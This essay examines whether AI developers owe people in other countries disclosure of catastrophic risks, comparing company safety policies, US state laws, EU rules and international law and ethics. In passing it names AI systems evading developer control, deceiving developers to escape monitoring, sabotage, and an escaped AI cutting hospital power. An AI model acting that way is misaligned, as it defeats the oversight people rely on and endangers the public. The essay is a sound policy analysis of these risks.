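# Duties of AI developers to disclose catastrophic risk to people in other countries

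## Who AI developers tell about catastrophic risk, and who is left out

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, and most have their headquarters in the United States or China. Lawmakers, outside researchers and the companies themselves take seriously the possibility that the failure or misuse of such a model could cause deaths on a large scale. Such a disaster could extend beyond the developer's home country. Since 2023 a number of companies have published voluntary policies on how they will handle these dangers and whom they will tell, and California and the European Union have since added legal duties. It is an open question in ethics and law what developers owe to people in other countries, most of whom have no such law to protect them.

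Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model, and its staff discover that the model can guide someone with a biology degree through most of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The company briefs officials in Washington, strengthens its security, and keeps using the model in-house, but tells no one else. An epidemic would threaten a family in Nairobi about as much as a family in Ohio, but only the adults in Ohio had a vote on the government that received the briefing and can help vote it out.

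The officials in Washington are part of the company's home government, the government of the country where it is based. The family in Nairobi is part of the foreign public, the people who live in other countries. The foreign public is distinct from foreign governments because a company could tell the Kenyan government everything and the family might still hear nothing. Did the company wrong the people it left out? If so, what should it have told them?

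### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk ordinarily means a chance of mass death or comparably severe damage, for example through AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines it more precisely as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the act in the online archive AGORA).

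The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. The act excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as the "lawful activity of the federal government". People outside the United States have more reason to be concerned about the second exception than Californians do.

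Fifty victims is a low threshold for "catastrophic", since a single airliner crash can kill more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the maker of ChatGPT wrote to meet its legal obligations, includes the same two figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for graver harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The argument about duties to foreigners mostly concerns harms well above California's threshold, because an incident with fifty victims will often affect only one country.

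Still, the Californian definition does not depend on where the victims live. Fifty-one deaths in Kenya count the same as fifty-one deaths in Fresno, so a developer that assesses its models under the act already has to consider people abroad.

### Four ways to tell someone

A developer can pass on what it knows through four channels, and different people can use each.

Anyone with an internet connection can read the documents that developers publish. The most familiar is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests it ran and their results. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which give the company's judgement of the overall danger from all of its released models.

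A confidential filing is a document that a law requires the developer to send to a particular public body. Officials there can read it and share it with anyone the law allows.

A briefing is a confidential account that the developer gives to officials it chooses. It can take place without a statute requiring it, and outsiders may never learn of it.

Model access, which is permission to use or test a model, is more useful than a warning because the recipient can check the danger for itself. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" would help test Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The phrase does not specify which governments are relevant. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise their governments on them, are obvious candidates, but only a minority of countries have one. Giving access is also riskier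 than giving a warning. Someone could think that a company must warn Kenyans about a danger without thinking that it must give Kenyan officials access to a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

When a developer publishes a system card on its website, a reader in Nairobi gets it at the same time as a reader in Sacramento. People abroad may find the document vague, late or hard to follow, but Californians may too, so people abroad are not being singled out. The dispute over what developers owe people in other countries is therefore about what developers do not publish, including redacted passages, findings about models that they keep in-house, what they learn in the months before a report comes out, and what they tell officials in private.

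Much of this unpublished material is operational detail, meaning information that would help someone cause the harm, such as an unpatched software flaw or a weapons protocol. Hardly anyone wants a developer to share it worldwide. There is less agreement about general risk information, which covers whether a danger exists, what kind it is, how likely and how large it may be, and what the company is doing about it. In the pathogen case, officials in Washington have this general information but the family in Nairobi does not.

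### What American companies have promised

The pathogen case follows a plan that Anthropic put in writing. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, its default safety standard. It also promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deployed a model. For models it did not deploy publicly, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity". Without a public release, the details would therefore probably go to the American government but not to the public in the United States or abroad.

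Version 3.4 of the policy, in force from 8 July 2026, no longer contains that promise or any other commitment to notify a government. The promise most likely disappeared in the February 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "comprehensive rewrite". The change log records no such deletion in the four updates since. The closest remaining commitment applies if a model could help a well-funded team develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In that case, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these with "policymakers", but the policy does not specify which country's.

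Anthropic has replaced the old notice with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It may redact a report to comply with the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or protect someone's privacy. It will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. If a report covers a model able to automate AI research and its redactions hide something important, at least one outside reviewer must see a fuller text and comment publicly.

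The new policy is arguably better for people abroad than the old one, because it puts them in the same position as Americans. It still has three weaknesses. First, Anthropic will publish within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, but only if the risks concern sabotage by the AI system itself or the automation of research. Help with pathogens is not covered, so under the policy's wording the company in the opening case could keep quiet for as long as it kept the model in-house. Second, the policy allows redactions for "national security restrictions", which a home government could presumably use to keep a finding from foreigners. Third, the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic could drop it, as it dropped a written promise to its own government after little more than a year.

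Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, commits the company to publishing, for major deployments, what it tested, what it found in each category of risk it tracks, and why it went ahead. OpenAI may summarise or redact this information to protect intellectual property or safety. On nuclear and radiological dangers, it said it would consult "appropriate US government actors", because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. That is a reasonable ground for consulting the US government, and it reflects secrecy laws that restricted who could receive nuclear information long before AI companies existed.

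Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, when OpenAI finds that it has a legal duty to report an incident, it sends the information to "appropriate authorities" by the deadline. In effect, this commitment covers only authorities that can compel OpenAI to report. Its staff also consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", which could include a warning to a foreign government but does not commit the company to giving one.

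Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used a similar phrase in 2025, "appropriate government authorities", without naming a country. When it announced the framework's September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would continue working with "industry, academia and government", which is no more specific. Such wording could be read to cover Kenya's government, but a company could also interpret it to cover nobody outside the United States and Britain.

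### What Chinese developers publish

In December 2025 the testing organisation METR counted twelve companies with a published policy of this type. Its list, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), includes Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, but no Chinese companies.

The fullest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of eight experts graded eight companies on evidence collected up to 8 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud each received an F on safety frameworks. The institute advised both to establish and publish a basic framework, including system cards and simple model evaluations. People in other countries would normally learn about a developer's risks from these documents. Z.ai, a third Chinese developer, received a D-minus and was advised to publish its full framework. Unlike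 the other two, it had let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship. These grades are a year old, and any of the three may have published more since.

Nationality does not fully explain the grades. All three Chinese firms scored above Meta on information sharing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also praised China's binding rules on incident reporting, which they thought gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western firms on some points.

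But an incident report under Chinese rules goes to the Chinese government. It tells people outside China about as little as a briefing in Washington tells people outside the United States. Like the family in Nairobi, an American cannot vote in the developer's country or see the report. This reversal is relevant to arguments that a developer's home government is the proper recipient.

### What American law requires

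SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States", but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

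Developers make their confidential disclosures to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, deaths or injuries after a model is stolen or its developer loses control of it, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

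In the pathogen case, the company owes no transparency report because it has not released the model. There has been no critical safety incident, because nobody has died and the model has deceived no one. The company would have to disclose the finding only in its periodic summary to the Office of Emergency Services, and only if its assessment of its internal use covers the finding. California exempts that summary from its public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read it. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that says nothing has made no statement. SB 53 therefore allows the company to tell neither Nairobi nor Ohio about the finding.

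According to AGORA's text of the act, the office or the state's Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list includes no foreign governments. From January 2027, the office must also write an annual summary of incidents for the Legislature and the Governor, with the details anonymised and combined.

A slightly broader clause gives the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That authority may be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", which a lawyer might argue includes the Kenyan police when the danger is in Kenya. But the duty applies only "as required by law", so this argument is probably weak.

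New York and Illinois have followed California. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Tam's *United States*, a legal guide for companies, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and annual independent audits under the Illinois law, SB 315, begin in 2028. State laws send incident reports to state authorities, as one would expect, since the federal government handles foreign relations. A state legislature can most naturally reach people abroad by requiring companies to publish information.

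*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out SB 53 will have consequences around the world. Who receives developers' reports could still change. As of 29 November 2026, no federal statute overrode the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state-law duties on developers in three areas, including risk transparency and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. Incident reports might then go to the federal government instead of the state. Neither change would help the reports reach people in other countries, such as Kenya.

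### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, the company must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A company that signs the accompanying code of practice also agrees to send the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release. An American developer that sells such a model in Europe therefore reports to a foreign regulator, which acts for people who don't vote in American elections.

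OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for this purpose, and it also serves as the public summary of the longer safety framework that the code calls for. Chinese firms have been slower, and at the end of 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to consider signing the code.

The European example is evidence that a developer can practically disclose risks to governments other than its own. It is weaker evidence that developers accept a duty to foreigners, because these companies report to the EU as a condition of selling in a large, rich market. If Kenya passed the same law, a developer could more easily afford not to sell there. The European duties also apply to models on the market, so they would do little to make a California company disclose risks from a model it does not release.

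| Rule or policy | Who receives unpublished information | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | Summaries of risk findings when a model comes out |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases; no promise to notify a government | A Risk Report every three to six months, with notice of redactions |
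| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | US government actors, on nuclear and radiological danger | Test results and reasoning for major deployments |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | "Appropriate authorities", for incidents the law makes reportable | The framework |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Appropriate government authorities" | The framework |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, November 2025 | Chinese authorities, for incidents | No full safety framework from any of the three |
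| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; incident reports may go on to other state bodies and the federal government | A framework, and a transparency report with each new model |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities, for incidents | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities, for incidents; independent auditors from 2028 | Safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries of frameworks and risk reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

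People tend to take one of three views of the company in the opening case. Some think it did its duty by telling its home government, because warning other countries is a job for governments. Others think that whoever creates a danger owes a warning to everyone exposed to it, so the company should have made sure that people abroad heard about the risk. Still others think the company may have been right not to warn people abroad, even if they might otherwise have a claim to be told, because a warning could help attackers or a rival state.

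## The view that telling the home government is enough

Someone can think the company in the pathogen case did its duty by briefing Washington and still think the family in Nairobi matters as much as the family in Ohio. They may think the Kenyan government should warn the family in Nairobi, and the American government should alert Kenya's. On this view, the company has to tell its home government the truth, promptly and in enough detail for officials to act on it. After that, the duty to warn others belongs to those officials.

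### Why a company might leave foreign warnings to its government

Nobody chose the company to deal with other countries. If it told Kenya's health ministry that an American product could help someone start an epidemic, Kenyan officials would reasonably ask whether the US government agreed, what it was doing about the danger, and whether they should restrict travel. The company could not answer these questions on the US government's behalf. It would also have to choose whom to warn first, and would be tempted to start where it has customers, so Germany might be warned long before Kenya.

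The home government is also better placed to check whether a warning is true. A developer may have reasons to exaggerate, because a dangerous model is also impressive, or to play down a finding that could delay a release. Officials with the right legal powers can demand the test results, ask their own biologists to repeat the work, and penalise a company that lies. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wanted the public bodies that receive developers' reports to be able to keep the information secure, understand it, and act on it impartially, with adequate resources and legal authority. Their examples were all American or British. A Kenyan official who gets an email from a Californian company has few ways to check it.

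Governments also have working relationships with each other, through embassies, health ministries and intelligence services. If the United States misleads Kenya, Kenya can protest, retaliate or, in some cases, take the dispute to an international court. Kenya has much less leverage over a foreign company that does no business there.

These are good reasons for a company to tell its home government first, but weaker reasons for it to tell nobody else. Developers already report to the European Union's AI Office, so dealing with a foreign authority can't be beyond a company's proper role. Kolt and colleagues themselves wanted developers to share findings about risk with other developers and vetted independent experts, as well as with governments. The argument from mandate shows that a company should not negotiate with Kenya over, say, travel restrictions, but not that it should withhold information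 about the risk from Kenya.

### What OpenAI's blueprint says about other countries

The premise behind this view appears in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law. OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". It argued that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to coordinate with other countries.

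The proposal would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without waiting. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they had responded. Independent assessors would periodically review powerful models that companies use only in-house, and would report to CAISI. In the pathogen case, the test before release would not yet apply, but an assessor might come across the finding and report it to CAISI.

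OpenAI wanted "democratic nations" to develop compatible safety rules, trusted channels for sharing information and coordinated responses to serious incidents. It also suggested that CAISI use what it learns to coordinate with "international partners". But it proposed no duty to warn any foreign government or its people. It did not specify which countries count as democratic nations or partners, so it is unclear whether Kenya is included. Outside those channels, people abroad would get what developers publish, after redactions.

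OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement. In the same document, it asks Congress to override state laws on these risks, which would leave it with fewer regulators to satisfy. That doesn't make the premise wrong, but a larger problem is that the premise is about who makes the rules. Telling Kenya about a danger takes no decision away from Washington, so someone could accept the whole blueprint and still think the company should have told Kenya as well.

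The premise also applies only to democracies. A Chinese developer that briefs Beijing has told a government that its public did not elect. Anyone who wants to apply the division of labour to China as well needs a reason other than elections for relying on states.

### Nagel and Goodin on duties to fellow citizens

The philosopher Thomas Nagel offered one such reason in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that some duties of justice arise only among people who live under the same state. In his view, a state owes its members a justification for the inequalities its laws produce, because it forces them to obey those laws while also acting in their name and expecting their support. An American can ask why the American tax system leaves her worse off than her neighbour, but a Kenyan cannot ask the United States why she is worse off than an American, because no state imposes laws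 on both of them in their name. Nagel thought that this applied even to unelected rulers, as long as they claimed to act for the people they ruled.

A defender of the company could try to extend this argument to information by arguing that people under one state owe each other an early account of the risk. People in Ohio would then have a claim to that account that people in Nairobi would lack.

This extension of Nagel's argument doesn't work very well. Nagel was writing mainly about economic inequality, and he accepted that some duties hold between any two people, whatever state they live under, including duties not to kill or enslave people and to rescue them from immediate danger. Warning people about an epidemic is much more like rescuing them than like giving them a share of national income, particularly when the one who could give the warning is also creating the danger. A defender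 might reply that the danger is not immediate, since nobody has yet misused the model. Still, Nagel's argument seems at most to support giving Americans something extra, such as a say in how their government regulates the company, and it does not justify leaving Kenyans uninformed.

Robert Goodin's *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) suits the view better. Goodin points out that states often treat foreigners more carefully than their own citizens. A government may dam a river even if this harms citizens downstream, or let factory fumes damage their property, but it may not do either to people across the border. It can tax and conscript its citizens wherever they live, but it can't conscript foreigners. So the special tie between fellow citizens can't simply be that they count for more.

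Goodin explained special duties as a way of sharing out general ones. If a swimmer gets into trouble off a crowded beach, everyone there has a duty to help, but a hundred rescuers would get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty is the general duty to rescue, which the others have handed to one person who can do it well. In the same way, each state looks after its own people because that is usually an efficient way to get everyone looked after.

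This is probably the best philosophical case for telling only the home government. On this view, everyone's life counts equally. Kenya's government is responsible for protecting the family in Nairobi, and it can do so if the company tells the US government and the US government tells Kenya's.

But the same argument limits the view. If the beach has no lifeguard, the other bathers can't stand by on the ground that rescue is a lifeguard's job. Goodin concluded that when no state protects someone, as with refugees and stateless people, the general duty to protect that person falls on everyone again. He also thought that where a state has the job but lacks the means, others should help it or change the arrangement.

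In the pathogen case, Kenya's government can protect the family only if someone has the job of telling it about the danger. If nobody does, the general duty to warn falls on whoever can carry it out. The company is an obvious candidate, since it knows the most and is running the model. Goodin's argument therefore excuses the company only if the US government has the job of telling Kenya.

### The steps from one government to another

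International law does make governments responsible for warning other countries about such risks, at least on paper. The fullest statement of this duty is in the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles place the main duties on the "state of origin", the state where the risk to other states arises, which here is the United States.

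It makes no difference that a private company runs the activity, because the state's role is to regulate the company. The International Law Commission's commentary (2001) mentions the chemical company Sandoz, which polluted the Rhine in 1986. The Swiss government accepted responsibility for regulating its pharmaceutical industry inadequately.

The risks covered by Article 2 include a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Whether a risk counts depends on the combined effect of how likely the harm is and how large it would be, although the International Law Commission put no numbers on either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths abroad would presumably qualify, while the same chance of a small chemical spill would not. The pathogen case fits the first description. Failing to notice the danger would not excuse the company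 or the government, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known.

Under article 7, the state must base any decision to authorise the activity on an assessment of the harm it could do abroad. The operator normally carries out the assessment, and the state takes responsibility for the conclusion. A developer's tests of its own model could form part of such an assessment.

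This step assumes that the state authorises the activity, and article 6 requires it to do so in advance. California's SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before training or using a model, and under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI could not refuse permission. A government would have trouble defending itself by saying that its own law required nothing more. The International Law Commission cited the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, about warships that private British yards had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take at home. The United States wanted a stricter standard, and the tribunal objected that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend insufficient laws.

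If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, article 8 requires the state to notify the countries at risk. It must send them the assessment and the technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for their reply before making its decision. The International Law Commission expected the notice to go through diplomatic channels. If the state finds out only later that another country is at risk, it must notify that country too. The division of labour depends on this notification, because Kenya's government would get the company's findings from Washington.

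Having the home government notify other states is awkward for AI. The International Law Commission had in mind activities that mostly threaten a few states, whereas an engineered epidemic could reach almost all of them. It did suggest that states could share information through an international organisation when many countries are concerned. Sending nearly two hundred governments the full technical basis of a finding about pathogens would also spread operational detail, though article 14, on national security, would let the US government withhold some of it. In six months the developer may also have moved on to a more capable model, so Kenya's reply would concern the old one.

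Either government may then ask for consultations under article 9. Both must seek a solution in good faith and weigh, among other things, the degree of risk, the cost of prevention and the value of the activity to the state of origin. Kenya could argue for more safeguards on behalf of the family in Nairobi, but it could not veto the work. If the talks failed, the United States could let the company continue, though it would still have to take Kenya's interests into account.

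A state that has not been notified can request notification under article 11, but it must have reasonable grounds to suspect a risk and must document them. Kenya could hardly do this in the pathogen case, because the company holds all the evidence.

Article 13 requires states to give the people at risk relevant information about the activity, the risk and the harm that might result, and then to "ascertain their views". According to the International Law Commission, states must do this for the public likely to suffer the harm, "whether their own or that of other States". The state of origin may inform people abroad directly or, if that is not practical, through their government. Kenya would also have to inform its own people before replying to Washington's notice. Confidentiality may limit public participation, but the Commission thought the article would fail in its purpose if governments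 gave out information without asking for a response.

Defenders of the home government's role do not usually argue that people abroad need never be told. If Washington briefed Kenyan ministers in confidence and no one told the public, the two governments would have dealt with each other properly under article 8 but would not have fulfilled article 13. The company can rely on the articles to argue that warning Kenyans is a job for states, but not that Kenyans need never be told.

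Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify other states of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means". Several earlier treaties impose similar duties, including the one on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. The finding in the pathogen case is probably not an emergency while the model stays in-house. If a thief copied the model, the finding might become one, and the US government would then have to tell Kenya as soon as it learned of the theft.

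### How far the articles bind anyone

The International Law Commission wrote the articles in the form of a treaty, but they have never entered into force as one. The UN General Assembly has only taken note of them and annexed them to a resolution.

States may have to follow much of the articles' content even without signing anything. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, argued that the main duties have become customary international law: to take due care, to authorise dangerous activities only after assessing them, and to inform and consult the states at risk. He led the International Law Commission's work on the articles in its final years, so he is not a neutral judge of their success, but he could point to several decisions of international courts.

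The decisions support him on the principle but also show that a breach may have little consequence. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on Uruguay's approval of pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A treaty between them required Uruguay to inform Argentina first, and it had not. According to Pemmaraju, the Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties but not its duty to prevent harm, and it held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. In 2015 the Court decided that Nicaragua had not needed to notify Costa Rica before dredging a river on their border, because the project posed no risk of significant harm. Both cases involved neighbours and rivers, whereas Kenya would be asking a court to apply the same duties to software on the other side of the world.

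The articles also bind states, not companies. If the US government never passes the finding on, Kenya's complaint is against the United States, and the company has not breached the articles. In law this favours the division-of-labour view, since the duty to warn other countries belongs to governments. Goodin's argument supports the company less, because the government is like a lifeguard who has signed no contract and risks little more than a reprimand for not attempting a rescue.

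### Whether AI development is the right kind of activity

Article 1 limits the articles to activities that may cause harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this condition to exclude matters such as monetary policy, which can also hurt people in other countries. It explained that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". In its example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode by accident, but not the danger that someone will decide to use the weapons in a war.

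A model's help with making a pathogen is close to the second danger. An epidemic is a physical harm, but it would begin only after someone had asked the model for help, made the pathogen and chosen to release it. A lawyer for Kenya could answer that the Commission was excluding the policy decisions of governments, and that a criminal's use of the model is a foreseeable hazard of running it, much as theft is a foreseeable hazard of storing explosives. That is reasonable, though the example of the stockpile counts against it.

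An AI system that escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's power supply would be more like the accidental explosion, because nobody would have decided to cause the harm. A sceptic could still doubt that a model is physical in the way a reservoir or a chemical plant is. Pemmaraju was open to applying the duties of care and cooperation to cyberattacks, but he presented this as a possible extension of the law. He cited the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who argued in 2018 that rules on environmental harm could be adapted to cyberattacks. He also thought that risks unconnected to an activity's physical consequences, which nobody can trace to a source, need a different legal basis.

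The duty to warn may not depend on article 1, because it is older than the articles. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines. As the International Law Commission noted, the Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity". Someone had plainly decided to lay the mines, but this intervening human decision, which is a problem under article 1, did not prevent the Court from holding Albania responsible.

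A minefield in a strait is a much more definite danger than a test result, and British ships were sailing straight towards it, so a court might well reject the comparison. But if the comparison holds, the company's briefing matters legally, because Albania was responsible on the basis that it knew of the mines. By telling Washington, the company would give the American government knowledge that could oblige it to warn Kenya. This is a better argument for the division of labour than anything in OpenAI's blueprint.

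AI also makes it harder to say which country is the state of origin. A Californian company may train a model in Texas and run copies of it in data centres abroad. The International Law Commission's main test was whose territory the activity takes place in, and where several states have jurisdiction, each must comply. A country that only hosts a data centre might therefore owe its neighbours a warning about a model it knows nothing about.

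Developing countries had a similar worry when the Commission was drafting the articles, according to Pemmaraju. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal in India, where an American multinational controlled the plant and the host state had little way to learn the risks. The test in the final commentary is whether the state knew, or should have known, that the activity was dangerous. For AI, this test points to the developer's home government, which is usually the one that can question the company.

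A different argument avoids the problem of physical consequences. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argued that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They based this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law.

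Druzin and colleagues began with the disagreement among scientists over whether AI threatens human survival at all. This is a harder case than one where everyone accepts that a danger exists and only its likelihood is unclear. They argued that precaution is meant for such disagreements, because the damage could be irreparable by the time there is proof. They noted that treaties and courts have extended the precautionary principle from the environment to public health and food safety, and they saw no reason not to extend it further.

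Other lawyers do see one. Druzin and colleagues acknowledged that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst holds that in general international law the precautionary principle applies only to the environment, and that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found no authoritative ruling that it binds all states. Critics also object that strict precaution forbids everything, because regulating a technology and leaving it alone both carry risks. The pathogen case depends less on the principle than the extinction case does, because the company has test results, and a government that ignored them would be ignoring evidence of a specific danger.

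The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, held in its *General Comment No. 36* (2018) that a state's duty to protect the right to life extends to people abroad if its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States has long maintained that the treaty does not apply outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The two governments with the most AI developers to regulate are therefore among the least likely to accept that they owe this duty to people in other countries.

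Even if they did accept the duty that Druzin and colleagues defended, it would only require them to regulate. Washington could fulfil it by ordering the company to lock the model away, without ever telling Kenya about it.

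## The view that everyone exposed is owed a warning directly

If Washington ordered the company to lock its model away and told nobody else, the family in Nairobi might still have a complaint, and it would be against the company. The company ran the model that put the family in danger. On this second view, it owed the family an account of that danger whatever the two governments did. The argument runs as follows:

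1. Someone who imposes a serious risk on another person needs a justification that this person could accept.
2. People cannot judge the justification, refuse the risk or prepare for it unless they know that the risk exists.
3. A person's nationality changes neither of these points.
4. So whoever creates a serious risk owes a warning to each person exposed to it.

People who think that telling the home government is enough can accept the third premise. Goodin did, since he counted everyone's life equally. The second premise is close to a truism, although what people can do with a warning varies. Unlike a patient warned about a drug, a family warned about an epidemic can't refuse the risk, but it can keep masks at home, ask its member of parliament what the health ministry is doing, or support a campaign against the company.

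The step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to defend. The premises show that the family should hear about the risk, but perhaps someone other than the company could tell them. Goodin's bathers had given the job of rescue to a lifeguard, and the company could say that it has given the job of warning foreigners to its government. But the bathers did not cause the swimmer's trouble. The company is more like someone driving a speedboat through a group of swimmers. He has to shout a warning himself unless he can hear the lifeguard shouting one. The company may therefore use any messenger, but it has to make sure that a warning reaches the people at risk.

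The first premise also leaves a gap, because it concerns a justification that the family *could* accept, and the company might have one. The model might speed up vaccine research, and the chance of theft might be tiny. If the family would have agreed after hearing this, it is less obvious that the company wronged them by keeping quiet. The best reply is probably that the company earns money from the model and is judging its own case. Unless outsiders know about the risk, nobody can tell whether the family could accept the company's justification or the company merely finds it convenient.

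### How a risk can wrong someone it never harms

Suppose nobody ever misuses the model and the company deletes it a year later. The family is no worse off, so what did the company do to them?

Most people think that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if they aren't hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrian she nearly hit, even if he never noticed the car. In *Imposing Risk*, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek (2017) tried to explain why, starting from the fact that most of the risks people now face come from other people, so someone is answerable for them.

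In Oberdiek's account, a risk reduces a person's autonomy by taking away safe options. If someone hides a trap on a path, walkers can no longer step there safely, even if they never do and never learn of the trap. A car weaving through traffic likewise makes it unsafe for the next driver to drift slightly out of her lane.

Kenneth Simons, who reviewed the book for the online law journal Jotwell, doubted that lost options are the real problem. He imagined a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so none of her choices has become more dangerous than the others. The surgeon has still plainly wronged her, and the simplest explanation is that she might die. An earlier Jotwell review, of the article in which Oberdiek first set out the theory, gave the example of someone who points a revolver with one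 bullet in its six chambers at a diner who hasn't noticed, and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and a moment later the diner has all the options he had before.

These are good objections to Oberdiek's theory of risk, but they count less against a duty to warn. If the surgeon later realises her mistake and says nothing, she deprives the patient of an important option, having the sponge removed. Her silence restricts the patient's choices even if the sponge does not. The company's silence also restricts the family's choices, to the extent that the family could act on a warning.

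Oberdiek thought that a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, which is close to the first premise. He also wanted people who impose risks to describe them in their gravest form. Under this rule, a mine owner has to consider the danger to miners, not the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Similarly, an AI developer would estimate the danger of an epidemic for people in cities with few hospital beds instead of using a world average. Simons complained that Oberdiek didn't say how narrowly to define the group at risk. For example, it is unclear whether the mine owner should use the risk to careless miners or to miners who are already ill.

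In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asked instead when people may expose others to risk at all. He assumed that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. Without exceptions, this right would forbid driving through any town where other people live. Hansson called the task of deciding which exceptions to allow the "exemption problem" and tried several rules for doing so.

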